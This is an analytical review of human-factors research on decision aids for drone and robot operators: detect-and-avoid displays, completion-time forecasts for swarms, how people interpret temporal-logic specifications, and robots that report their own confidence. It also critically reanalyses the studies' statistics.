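A system can avoid livelocks by recommending a complete route around the other aircraft and back to the destination. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) compares ACAS Xu's bands with such a system, which uses the intended routes of both aircraft and a path-planning method called A*. In earlier simulations, drones with ACAS Xu lost well clear in 25% of runs, while drones with the route system never did. The drones with ACAS Xu also flew nine times as much extra distance.

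Nine professional remote pilots with 30 to 2,000 hours of experience watched recordings of both displays during a video call of 70 to 90 minutes. The recordings showed the crossing from the worked example and a second encounter in which the courses differed by 45 degrees. The pilots rated what they saw but did not fly, so the study did not measure flying performance or response times. It also did not measure workload.

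In the recordings with bands, the drone turned left about 100 seconds before the collision would have happened, and then turned back and forth. It passed in front of the other drone in the first encounter, but in the second it flew parallel to it without getting past. With route guidance, the drone turned right about 160 seconds before the collision and passed behind the other drone in both encounters. It stayed well clear with both systems.

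Eight of the nine pilots preferred the route and one had no preference. They also rated the route system as significantly more competent and trustworthy, and agreed more with the drone's turns. Average agreement with the turns fell as low as 42% with the bands but never below 75% with the route, on a scale where 50% is neutral. The difference in perceived risk was only just significant (p = 0.049).

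After each recording, the pilots had to identify what had happened by picking the correct picture of the two flight paths from six. They were right 78% of the time with the bands and 81% with the route, which is not a significant difference, even though they found it easier to see how the route would take them safely past the other drone.

The comparison disadvantaged the bands relative to the route. A simulated pilot flew the drone in the recordings and always took the nearest edge of the band. Several participants said they would have turned right early and passed behind, which the bands allowed. Their low ratings of the bands may therefore reflect the simulated pilot's choices as much as the display. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that bands might do better if pilots could fly the drone themselves, or in encounters with other angles and speeds.

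The route system also needs information about where the other aircraft intends to go. DAIDALUS and ACAS Xu need only its measured position and movement, so they can also handle an aircraft that shares no flight plan. One participant suggested adding the recommended route to a display that already shows the bands.

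## Experiments with forecasts for drone swarm operators

NASA's trials compared ways of showing guidance to professional pilots. Abioye and colleagues used the parcel mission to test something more basic: whether operators do better with a forecast than without one, and whether the forecast has to be right. They ran three experiments with 60 people each, and every participant completed two missions:

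- Experiment 1: one mission with the forecast from predictive formal modelling (PFM), one with no forecast.
- Experiment 2A: one mission with random predictions, one with no forecast.
- Experiment 2B: one mission with the PFM forecast, one with random predictions.

In each experiment, half of the participants used the two displays in the opposite order. Abioye and colleagues had already published experiment 1 in 2024, so the two papers cover 180 people in total, not 240.

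### The participants and the mission

The researchers recruited people in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants' average age was 36. About 31% said they were familiar with drones or swarm robotics, but only 3% had first-hand experience. Each person received £9 for a session that lasted 34 minutes on average. They first watched a briefing video, had to answer at least two of three questions about the task correctly, and practised on a tutorial mission. After each of the two real missions, they filled in the workload and usability questionnaires.

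The missions ran in HARIS, the simulator that also supplies the data for the forecasts. Hunt, Ryan and colleagues describe it in *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (2023) as a web application for experiments in which people supervise swarms. It opens in a browser, which makes large online studies practical, and can also connect to physical drones. Its developers based the design on an earlier study with 100 online participants, interviews with six drone pilots and a survey of 26 swarm researchers.

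Participants had the usual six minutes and £2,000 to deliver 40 parcels. Both versions of the display showed the map, the mission's progress, the current upkeep and a score. A new drone appeared at the hub and took a parcel straight away. The "remove" button was slower, because it removed the next drone to return to the hub. The version with predictions also showed the estimated completion time and the what-if figures on the buttons.

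### The random-prediction control

People sometimes do better with a tool simply because they believe it helps. To test for this placebo effect, the researchers built a random-prediction control. It looked exactly like the PFM display, but at each update the program picked a new random number between 200 and 400 seconds and added it to the current mission time. Any apparent effect of adding a drone on the prediction was therefore a coincidence.

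The numbers on the buttons were equally meaningless. If the program drew each figure separately, the "add" button would have shown an average change of more than a minute, and half the time it would have shown an extra drone slowing the mission down.

However, the shortest time the display could predict was 200 seconds, even with one parcel left, so its predictions became more pessimistic as the mission went on.

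| Mission time | Random prediction | Chance that it is later than six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 3:20 to 6:40 | 20% |
| 1:00 | 4:20 to 7:40 | 50% |
| 2:00 | 5:20 to 8:40 | 80% |
| 2:40 | 6:00 to 9:20 | 100% |
| 5:00 | 8:20 to 11:40 | 100% |

From 2 minutes 40 seconds onwards, this display showed every participant who had it a forecast that the mission would be late, however many drones were flying. Anyone who believed the forecast had a constant reason to add more drones. One participant in experiment 2B wrote that the estimate rose faster than expected and was a struggle to bring back down.

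### Results

The table gives the averages for each display. "Finished" means that all 40 parcels arrived within six minutes.

| Experiment and display | Finished | Completion time | Parcels delivered | Drones used | Cost per parcel | Workload | SUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no forecast | 29 of 60 | 329 s | 38.80 | 5.79 | £52.85 | 4.74 | 74.38 |
| 1, PFM | 46 of 60 | 314 s | 39.55 | 6.10 | £52.83 | 4.77 | 70.75 |
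| 2A, no forecast | 25 of 60 | 333 s | 38.50 | 5.57 | £51.46 | 4.78 | 71.00 |
| 2A, random | 46 of 60 | 302 s | 39.61 | 6.45 | £54.40 | 5.03 | 65.50 |
| 2B, random | 49 of 60 | 297 s | 39.53 | 6.68 | £55.47 | 5.00 | 67.21 |
| 2B, PFM | 46 of 60 | 313 s | 39.67 | 6.29 | £53.51 | 5.19 | 69.33 |

In experiment 1, the PFM forecast significantly reduced the completion time (p = 0.022) and increased the number of parcels delivered (p = 0.008). It did not significantly change the number of drones used (p = 0.082) or the cost per parcel (p = 0.988).

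Experiment 2A makes the benefit of the real forecast harder to interpret, because random predictions also raised the number of people who finished, from 25 to 46. They shortened missions by 31 seconds on average, about twice the gain from the real forecast. They also led people to use more drones and spend more per parcel. All four differences were significant at about the 0.001 level.

In the direct comparison, PFM was significantly better than random predictions on cost per parcel (p = 0.034) and drones used (p = 0.049). Missions were shorter with random predictions, but not significantly (p = 0.072), and the number of parcels delivered was almost the same (p = 0.459). Both averages for parcels delivered were within half a parcel of the maximum, which left little room for a difference.

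Most failed missions came close to succeeding. In experiment 1, the 31 unfinished missions without a forecast fell short by an average of about 2.3 parcels. Slightly changing the number of drones, or adding a drone a little earlier, could turn many such missions into successes.

The average completion times include missions that ran out of time, so they don't directly show how long successful missions took. If unfinished missions were counted as 360 seconds, successful missions in experiment 1 took about 296 seconds on average without a forecast and about 300 with it. The forecast therefore helped more people finish but did not make successful missions faster. In experiments 2A and 2B, successful missions with random predictions took only about 283 seconds.

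### Information, prompt or alarm

These results have at least three possible explanations. The forecast may give operators useful information about how many drones they need. Any prediction, right or wrong, may prompt them to think about the deadline and act sooner. Or predictions that delivery will be late may alarm them into adding drones, which gets the parcels delivered but wastes money.

Alarm explains the results with random predictions better than it explains the others. In experiment 2A, participants with random predictions used 0.88 more drones than those without a forecast and spent about £174 more per mission. In experiment 2B, they used 0.39 more drones than those with PFM and spent about £70 more. Both cost differences are estimates based on multiplying the cost per parcel by the number delivered. In 2B, participants with random predictions also finished with more than a minute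 to spare, as one would expect if they were trying to correct a delay that did not exist.

The real forecast increased the number of people who finished almost as much as random predictions did, with much smaller increases in fleet size and cost. In experiment 1, 17 more people finished, while the average fleet grew by only 0.31 drones and the average mission cost only about £38 more. This suggests that the forecast did more than frighten people into spending. But the comparison with random predictions is between two experiments with different participants, and the direct test in experiment 2B found a modest saving of about £2 per parcel, or 3.5%.

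With the forecast, participants in experiment 1 used more drones than without it for the first three quarters of the mission, and fewer at the end. Abioye and colleagues suggest that people without a forecast realised very late that they might not finish, and then rushed to catch up. This is plausible, because the nearest-first rule makes early progress look better than it is. But a simple prompt would produce the same pattern, since an operator who sees a yellow number after one minute may add a drone without otherwise using the number.

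In experiment 2A, the number of drones rose sharply about five minutes into the missions with random predictions, then fell. The researchers think that participants first believed they would fail and then realised that the predictions were wrong. But many successful missions had ended by then, and if the graph leaves them out, the pattern could instead arise because the average covers a different, slower group of people. The paper doesn't specify how the graph treats finished missions.

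The researchers conclude that the mission may have been so simple that people needed only a hint about whether they would finish in the next few minutes, rather than an accurate forecast. They expect accuracy to matter more in complicated missions that an operator cannot judge alone. Both ideas are reasonable, but the experiments do not test the second. They also provide only a weak test of the first, because the random display was a poor substitute for a simple hint. From 2 minutes 40 seconds, it showed everybody the same unfavorable forecast.

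The PFM display was also somewhat alarming, because its 99% completion time was later than the expected finish, and the successful missions did end about a minute before the deadline. Some of PFM's benefit may therefore have the same cause as the benefit of the random predictions.

A better control could replay the forecasts from another participant's mission. The display would be green, yellow and red about as often as the real one, but it would not respond to the operator's own decisions. If people still finished as often and as efficiently, the information in the forecast would not explain the benefit. To test the prompt without any prediction, a separate group could receive only a message after three minutes that the remaining parcels have longer trips.

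### Tests that ignore the pairing

Each participant used two displays, so the natural analysis compares each person's two missions. This paired comparison cancels out differences between people, such as how quickly they work or how freely they use drones. The reported results instead match an analysis that treats the 120 missions in each experiment as the work of 120 different people.

The published averages and standard deviations reproduce the reported test statistics only if the two sets of missions are treated as independent. The p-values also fit this assumption. For drones used in experiment 2B, the paper gives F = 3.960 with 59 degrees of freedom, which would mean p = 0.051, just above the usual 5% limit. The reported p = 0.049 requires 118 degrees of freedom, the number for 120 separate people.

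Correcting this could strengthen some findings, because a paired test is more sensitive than the one the researchers used if people who are fast with one display also tend to be fast with the other. In experiment 2B, a correlation of only about 0.2 between a person's two completion times would make the 16-second advantage of random predictions significant. The reported lack of a significant time difference between the two displays may therefore depend on the choice of test. The savings in cost and drones with PFM could also become clearer.

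The choice also affects how likely the experiments were to detect an effect. The researchers planned their sample size for an effect of 0.2. On the usual scale for this kind of test, 60 people per group would reveal such an effect only about 58% of the time if the groups were independent. Testing 60 people twice would reveal it about 86% of the time if the correlation between their two results were 0.5.

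Another reason for caution about the smaller effects is that each experiment tested four measures of performance, which makes it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance. Dividing the 5% threshold by four to allow for this gives 0.0125. All four results in experiment 2A remain significant at that threshold, as does the result for parcels delivered in experiment 1. The two advantages of PFM over random predictions do not, at least with the p-values as reported.

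The results for the number of people who finished are more reliable. Abioye and colleagues report these counts without a significance test, and a paired test requires the number of people who succeeded with one display but failed with the other. The totals still limit what that number could be. In experiment 1, the least favourable case for PFM is that 31 people finished only with the forecast, 14 finished only without it and 15 finished both times. Even then, an exact paired test gives p = 0.016. The least favourable case in experiment 2A gives p = 0.004, so both kinds of prediction helped people finish in time.

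In experiment 2B, by contrast, no arrangement of the participants could make the difference between 46 and 49 finishes significant. The displays may still differ, because the data, if treated as coming from separate groups, are compatible with a finish rate for PFM from about 20 percentage points lower to 10 points higher.

### Workload

According to the paper's abstract, PFM improved performance without significantly increasing workload. A non-significant difference is weak evidence that workload did not rise, since a small or noisy experiment can miss a real increase. The researchers therefore added equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore. They set the limit at 0.5 points in either direction.

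According to *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, a guide to the method, a test at the 5% level requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within the chosen limits. The intervals published for the experiment cannot be right, because each should contain the observed difference and none does, even with the signs reversed. One also has its ends in the wrong order. The last column of the table gives intervals recalculated from the published averages and standard deviations, again assuming that the missions are independent.

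| Comparison | Observed difference | Interval in the paper | Recalculated 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFM minus no forecast | 0.03 | −0.32 to −0.281 | −0.43 to 0.49 |
| Random minus no forecast | 0.25 | −0.27 to −0.33 | −0.22 to 0.72 |
| PFM minus random | 0.19 | −0.37 to −0.34 | −0.30 to 0.68 |

The first comparison still narrowly passes after the correction, so the main claim about PFM and workload is still supported. The other two fail, so the experiments do not establish that random predictions leave workload unchanged, or that workload is the same with PFM as with random predictions.

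Paired data could narrow the intervals. For the other two comparisons to pass, the correlation between a person's two workload ratings would need to be about 0.73 in experiment 2A and 0.62 in experiment 2B. Two ratings from the same person, with only one mission between them, might well be that strongly correlated, but the paper does not report the correlations.

The limit of 0.5 is hard to interpret. The researchers cite as its source *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, a 2018 tutorial by Lakens, Scheel and Isager, which explains various ways to choose the smallest difference that matters. An earlier primer, *Equivalence Tests*, notes that such limits can be in points on the questionnaire or in standard deviations. If 0.5 means half a standard deviation, it corresponds to about 0.8 points here, and all three comparisons pass. But that is a large difference to count as "no change",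 and the paper doesn't explain why an operator could ignore an increase of that size.

### Usability

In both experiments that included a mission without a forecast, participants gave the display without predictions a higher usability score. Scores were 3.6 points lower with PFM and 5.5 points lower with random predictions. Neither difference was significant, but the researchers did not run an equivalence test for usability. For PFM, an ordinary 95% interval runs from a loss of about 9.5 points to a gain of about 2. The results are compatible with both no change and a noticeable decline, so the conclusion that PFM did not affect usability is too strong.

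The paper treats an SUS score of 68 as the threshold for good usability and describes both displays in experiment 2B as above it, but the display with random predictions scored 67.21. The error matters little, because scores of 67 and 69 indicate similar usability and the two displays did not differ significantly. *Usability Validation of an Integrated Hemodynamic and Pulmonary Monitoring System*, a 2026 study of medical equipment, places 68 at the 50th percentile of SUS scores, so a system that just meets the threshold is only average.

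An average score is still respectable for a display that people had used for only a few minutes. The random display scored surprisingly close to the real one, even though its central number was useless. Some participants did notice the problem, and in experiment 2A, five of the 20 people who left comments complained that the estimated time was inaccurate, compared with one of 20 in experiment 1. The researchers treat these few volunteered remarks as anecdotal.

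### A budget that almost nobody met

Very few participants met both of their objectives, so the researchers also counted the missions that finished in time at a cost within 10% of the budget, between £1,800 and £2,200.

| Experiment and display | Finished in time | Also within £2,000 | Also between £1,800 and £2,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no forecast | 29 | 3 | 19 |
| 1, PFM | 46 | 4 | 35 |
| 2A, no forecast | 25 | 4 | 19 |
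| 2A, random | 46 | 6 | 25 |
| 2B, random | 49 | 3 | 26 |
| 2B, PFM | 46 | 4 | 30 |

Only 24 of the 360 missions finished on time and within £2,000. Abioye and colleagues acknowledge that the budget was too strict and barely attainable. Under the instructions as given, four people met both limits with the forecast and three without it, so the forecast made no visible difference to success.

The wider range gives PFM a better result. In experiment 1, successes rose from 19 to 35, which is significant at the 5% level, though only barely in the least favourable arrangement of participants. PFM's lead of 30 to 26 over random predictions is not significant in any arrangement. The researchers also compare the 35 successes with PFM in experiment 1 to the 25 with random predictions in experiment 2A, a ratio of 1.4. These results come from separate groups of people, and the difference is not significant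 either (p = 0.07).

The researchers chose the wider range after finding that hardly anyone met the original budget, so these counts are best read as a description, not a planned test. The range also makes it unclear what participants were trying to do. Someone who saw halfway through that the money would run out may have given up on the budget and concentrated on the deadline. The forecast display would have helped with that, because its most prominent addition was the completion time.

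The reported costs also disagree with the printed upkeep formula, 0.1n² + 1.3 pounds per second for n drones. By this formula, a PFM mission in experiment 1, with an average of 6.10 drones for 314 seconds, should have cost about £1,580, but the reported cost per parcel implies about £2,090. Varying the fleet size around the same average would raise the cost, because the formula squares the number of drones, but even an operator who kept switching between three and ten drones would have spent only about £1,960.

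The gap is similar for all six sets of missions. After allowing for differences between participants, the formula underestimates the cost by £440 to £490, or about £1.50 per second. A fixed charge missing from the printed formula would explain this. In that case, the formula would still give the correct added cost of one more drone, but it could not predict the cost of a whole mission. It would also make the £2,000 budget look fairly easy to meet, although almost everyone who finished exceeded it.

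### What differed besides the forecast

In experiments 1 and 2A, the buttons showed the cost of adding or removing a drone only when the display also showed predictions. Participants without a forecast had to work out from the upkeep how much another drone would cost, and the researchers had made the formula nonlinear to make this hard. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from seeing the costs. Abioye and colleagues mention this problem. It does not affect experiment 2B, where both displays showed the same kind of cost information.

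The tutorial could have widened the gap further. Everyone practised with the PFM display, so in the missions without a forecast they lost a tool they had just learned to use. A group trained without it might have paid more attention to the map and the percentage of parcels delivered, and done better. The tutorial may also have helped the random predictions, since participants had first seen the same display with genuine forecasts.

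Alternating the order of the displays spreads the effect of practice evenly but does not remove it. A participant who saw the real forecast first might have learned that six or seven drones are about right and used that number again in the second mission. This would make the forecast look less useful than it is. A participant who saw random predictions first might have distrusted the real ones later. The paper gives no separate results for the first and second missions. Comparing only the first missions would avoid these carry-over effects, but would leave only 30 people per display.

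The researchers also tried to measure trust and acceptance, but neither questionnaire gave reliable scores. The evidence on how people responded to a misleading display is therefore limited to performance, workload, usability and a few comments.

The missions were easier to forecast than real ones. The model used the simulator's own rates, all the drones were alike, none failed, and communication was perfect. The operators were beginners with a few minutes of practice. Experts might gain less from a forecast because they already know how many drones a mission needs, or more because they know when to doubt the forecast. Abioye and colleagues suggest a study of operators with at least five years of experience.

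### Reanalysis and later work

*Research Data for Paper* (Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) makes the survey questions, anonymised answers and mission results public, so anyone can now check much of this. Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis or repeated the experiments yet.

A reanalysis could start by using paired tests and by analysing the first missions alone. It could also use the answers participants gave at the end of the session, which the paper does not report. They rated the accuracy of the estimated time, chose the display they preferred and said whether they had used the estimate. If the benefit of random predictions came from people who believed them, those who reported using the estimate should have added more drones than those who ignored it.

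Some of the same researchers have since used HARIS to study how changes in the size of a swarm affect operators' workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of moving drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

Compared with when the swarm's size had stayed constant, people rated their workload the same or lower when it had grown slightly since the previous clip, and the same or higher when it had shrunk slightly, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy. After changes of eight or more, the pattern in workload faded, while accuracy fell when the swarm grew and improved when it shrank.

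Those results come from averages and standard errors, without significance tests, and no clip included a forecast. The task is also different, because a parcel operator doesn't need to track every drone. But if the pattern carries over, an operator who removes a drone to save money may not feel their workload drop right away. A forecast that encourages people to keep adjusting the fleet, as one participant in experiment 1 did to stay near six minutes, could then add some workload. A single questionnaire at the end of the mission would not separate that workload from the rest.

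## Whether operators understand predictions and rely on them rightly

In the parcel missions, more people finished in time with a forecast on the screen, but the results did not show why. For a forecast to work as intended, the operator has to understand it, believe it, and act on it when, and only when, it is right. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, 2022) makes a related distinction for robots that assess their own abilities, with separate measures for the assessment, its communication and the human's understanding of it.

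Suppose the parcel display shows an estimated completion time of 6 minutes 20 seconds, in red. This means that the chance of finishing by the six-minute deadline is below 99% unless the operator changes the fleet. Understanding, belief or action can fail while the other two hold:

- An operator takes 6:20 for the expected finish, believes it and adds a drone. If the mission did need another drone, the action is right although the reading is wrong.
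- An operator reads the number correctly but considers the model too pessimistic, and adds the necessary drone only because a supervisor insists on it.
- An operator reads the number correctly and believes it, but is busy with another task and adds the drone too late. Or a headwind has made the model wrong, the number is green, and an operator who understands and believes it does nothing.

A trust questionnaire measures only belief, and a log of button presses measures only action, so neither shows whether the operator understood the forecast.

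### Judging a temporal specification

One way to explain a monitor's verdict is to show the operator the specification. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that described temporal logic as easy for people to interpret, none of which had tested this on anyone but the authors. They therefore tested it with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

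Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win the game, whether some plans that met it would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases, after training and practice questions with feedback. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

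The average accuracy was 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would have given 33%, and always answering "valid" would have given about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants leaned towards answering "valid" and were mostly right about valid specifications but mostly wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

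Neither the format nor the complexity of the specification made a significant difference. Participants preferred the English text but were no more accurate with it. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but the 13 experts were about as confident when wrong as when right.

A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether working through examples would help. Its 55 participants answered either "valid" or "invalid". Before answering, two groups had to draw example runs, either three winning runs to support "valid" or one losing run to support "invalid". For one of these groups, a runtime monitor rejected any run that broke the specification. A third group answered without having to draw runs.

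Accuracy was 67% for the group with the monitor, 66% for the group that drew runs without it and 62% for the group that drew nothing. These differences were not significant, although drawing roughly doubled the time people spent. Unlike in the first experiment, people were not significantly better at judging valid specifications than invalid ones.

The drawings suggest why the examples did not help. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn runs that met it. They had found winning runs but missed a losing run that also met the specification. People who correctly answered "invalid" more often drew a losing run that broke the specification, which is not a valid reason for that answer.

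An operator who receives an alarm has an easier task, because the monitor has already detected the violation and the operator needs to understand only one run. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic judged single traces. Those participants were more accurate, but they also had more training and only two answers to choose from. Even so, one group was not reliably right about traces that violated the formula.

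People can misread small formulas too. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses a quiz question about which traces satisfy "F(Red) and F(Green)". The formula requires each light to come on at some point, but they need not be on at the same time. An operator who thought they had to be on together would mistake a trace where they came on separately for a violation.

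These results are a reason to show an operator the events that broke a rule, such as "red reading at waypoint 2, then a move to waypoint 3", instead of the formula G (red → X home). Neither experiment tested such a display. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs beside a specification, and Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could search for runs that only just satisfy it, because people tend to miss these.

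Example runs can also help people write specifications. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program shows runs to a user who knows the intended behaviour but cannot write it in temporal logic. The user labels each run as acceptable or not, and the program discards every candidate formula that is inconsistent with the label.

### One forecast in four forms

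A forecast doesn't have to appear on the screen as a formula, but its form still affects what an operator can learn from it. In an earlier example, the swarm had almost an 80% chance of finishing on time and a 99% chance of finishing within 6 minutes 20 seconds. The table shows this forecast in four forms. The verbal label comes from the five-point scale, from "very bad" to "very good", used in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022). The paper's score is not a plain probability, but the table treats it as one for comparison.

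| Form | What the operator sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 80% | How late the mission might be |
| Colour | Red | How serious the problem is |
| Time | 6:20 | That this is a cautious bound, not the expected finish |
| Verbal label | "Good" | Where one label ends and the next begins |

The same forecast is red on one display and "good" on another because the colour depends on a 99% standard and the label on a much lower one. Both displays are correct by their own standards, but they would probably lead operators to act differently.

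The evidence for each form comes from different tasks, so it cannot show which is best. Abioye and colleagues did not compare their completion time with the percentage it replaced. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which showing people an image classifier's confidence values did not increase their trust, which depended mostly on how often the classifier was right.

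Colour is quick to read, and coloured health readings were part of the redesign that shortened the drone checks in Porat and colleagues' study, but those colours marked current faults, not forecasts. In the parcel missions, the colour and the time always appeared together, so their effects cannot be separated. Random times also helped people finish, so the benefit is not evidence that anyone read the times correctly.

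Conlon and colleagues found that verbal labels change what people do. But what a label means depends on cut-offs that the operator may never see. On a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0.8 would be "good" under the researchers' 2022 cut-offs and "very good" under their 2024 ones.

Operators' preferences alone are not enough to choose a format. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study preferred a format that did not make them more accurate, and the remote pilots who preferred route guidance to bands had not flown with either.

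### Robots that report their own confidence

Conlon and colleagues tested verbal labels with 155 people recruited online. Each person supervised a simulated robot that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored. The mission failed if the robot entered a crater. Debris could push the robot off course, but only when the robot was driving itself. At any time, participants could take over the driving, hand it back or abort the mission.

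Before a mission, the display could show a sentence such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". A program generated this sentence by simulating the robot's drive 100 times. Each run lost 1 point per move, gained 100 for reaching the goal and lost 100 for hitting a crater. The program then compared the total gains of the runs that ended above zero with the total losses of those that ended below, and converted the result into one of the five labels.

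Suppose a successful run takes 30 moves and earns 70 points, while a failed run hits a crater after 15 moves and loses 115. If 80 of the 100 runs succeed, the gains are 5,600 points and the losses 2,300, so the label should be favourable. Gains and losses balance when about 62 runs succeed. Participants, however, learned that "fair" meant an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. The printed conversion formula presumably contains an error, because it cannot produce a score below zero, yet participants saw "bad" and "very bad" reports.

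Conlon and colleagues assigned each participant either informed reports, computed in this way, or random reports, in which the program picked one of the five labels with equal probability. They also assigned each participant a robot that either drove well or chose its moves at random half the time. Everyone completed some missions without reports. Participants did not know which kind of report or robot they had.

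As the paper describes the method, the simulations always used the good driving policy. If so, even the informed reports were too optimistic about the robots that drove badly.

#### Failures and aborted missions

Participants had fewer failures with informed reports than with no reports (p < 0.0001), but they also aborted more missions when they saw a report. The test compared successes, failures and aborts together, so it does not show that more robots reached the goal. Some participants may have aborted missions that would otherwise have failed.

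The bonus payments made aborting attractive. Participants began each mission with 5 points and lost all of them for a failure, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for every move they drove themselves. Driving 30 moves by hand lost them as many points as aborting, and still carried the risk of a crater. Anyone who believed a "very bad" report had good reason to abort straight away. In a real rescue mission, an abort could have much worse consequences.

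The researchers call the effect on outcomes moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the test statistic they report gives a V of only 0.15, which is usually considered small. The test also treats the 904 missions as independent, although each participant completed about eight. People differ in skill and caution, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value indicates.

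A larger problem is that the main comparison leaves out the random reports, so it cannot show whether people benefited from the information in the reports or only from a reminder to be careful. Two of the five labels are warnings, so random reports could also have prompted many people to drive by hand or abort, much as random predictions prompted parcel operators to add drones. Conlon and colleagues could have checked this, because 333 of their 1,237 missions had random reports, but they chart the outcomes of these missions without testing the difference.

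#### Trust and control

Participants also rated the robot's reliability and capability after each group of missions. Both ratings were much higher for robots that drove well. They were only slightly higher with informed reports than without reports, and neither difference was significant (one-sided p = 0.25 for reliability and 0.06 for capability). The paper's conclusion nevertheless mentions small improvements in trust. The questionnaire may have missed part of the reports' effect, because participants could have rated only the robot's driving.

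What people did was more revealing. Conlon and colleagues measured the balance of control as:

(robot's moves − participant's moves) / (all moves)

The result is 1 if the robot drove the whole way and −1 if the participant did. Participants did significantly more of the driving after a "bad" or "very bad" report than after a "good" or "very good" one. They understood the labels well enough to act on them, and evidently believed them.

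But participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. If all the reports had been accurate, this would have looked like good judgement. Participants had few missions in which to discover that a robot's reports were unreliable, so the experiment does not show whether people would stop following bad reports with more experience. Another paper by the same group, *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'*, concludes that self-assessments helped operators understand when they could rely on a robot. Because people tended to follow inaccurate reports too, this holds only when the assessments are sound.

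### Reports that change during a mission

A report made before the mission can become outdated if debris blocks the path. Repeating all the simulations every second would keep it current but take a lot of computing. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) therefore repeat them only when something unexpected happens.

Their program saves the simulated runs and compares them with the robot's progress. It calculates a surprise index, which is the probability of an observation less likely than the real one. Suppose the simulations put the robot 10 metres along its path by now, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but it has travelled only 8 metres. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the index is about 0.046. If the threshold is 0.05, the index is below it, so the program runs new simulations and updates the report.

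Conlon and colleagues tested whether it helps to update a simulated robot's confidence scores during a mission. The robot used its scores to choose one of three delivery points. When obstacles moved, it completed significantly more deliveries with updated scores than with a single score from the start. Updating made no difference when nothing moved. The updates therefore contained useful information, but no people took part in the test.

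Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, added a physical robot. In simulation, each check for surprises took about 3 milliseconds, while a new assessment took 46 seconds on average. A higher threshold made the reports more accurate but triggered more of these slow assessments. An operator may therefore have to choose between using an outdated report and waiting for a new one.

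In ten demonstrations, a cardboard box blocked the robot's path. The robot stopped, and its report changed to "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box and handed back control. The report then changed to "very good confidence", and the robot reached the goal. The demonstrations show that the system works, but they do not show whether other operators would use it well, because the supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what the reports meant and did not need to decide whether to trust them.

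The reports can also be wrong for reasons that a surprise index does not reveal. The robot's model needs to include each obstacle and how it affects the task. Conlon and colleagues note that a cardboard box and a concrete block can be the same size, but a robot can drive over the box more easily.

Later work extended the idea to other settings. Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, argue that such reports could match operators' trust to an aircraft's abilities. Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues (2025), in *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration*, took the research to the Mars Desert Research Station. A project page, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, describes a study in which 21 people supervised a real robot with updated reports while completing other tasks.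 These conditions are closer to an operator's normal work, but the page gives no results yet.

### Better confidence at the same accuracy

Warmsley and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the quality of a machine's self-assessment matters. They asked 16 engineers and scientists at their laboratory to work with an image classifier that labelled photographs of animals and vehicles. For each of 50 images, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and participants had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves. Afterwards they saw the classifier's label and confidence score, and rated their trust.

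Each participant worked with two versions of the classifier. Both versions were right 80% of the time, so each made about ten errors. One used the probability it assigned to its own label as its confidence, while the other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. The table gives the averages for the eight participants in the first round.

| | Class probability | Trained self-assessment |
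|---|---|---|
| Classifier's errors that participants let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Correct team labels | 90% | 95% |

All three differences were significant. With the better self-assessment, participants relied on the classifier more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. A display that merely made people more cautious would have reduced their reliance in both cases. Trust was also 34% higher. In a second round, with eight other people and a different rule for requesting help, the improvements were again significant and trust was 52% higher.

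The study's conditions made it unusually easy to rely on the classifier appropriately. Participants could recognise a horse or a ship for themselves, whereas a swarm operator cannot check a predicted completion time by looking at the map. Participants also learned after every image whether the classifier had been right, while an operator may have to wait until the end of a mission to find out whether a prediction was right. All the participants had experience with artificial intelligence.

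### Adding a confidence level or an explanation

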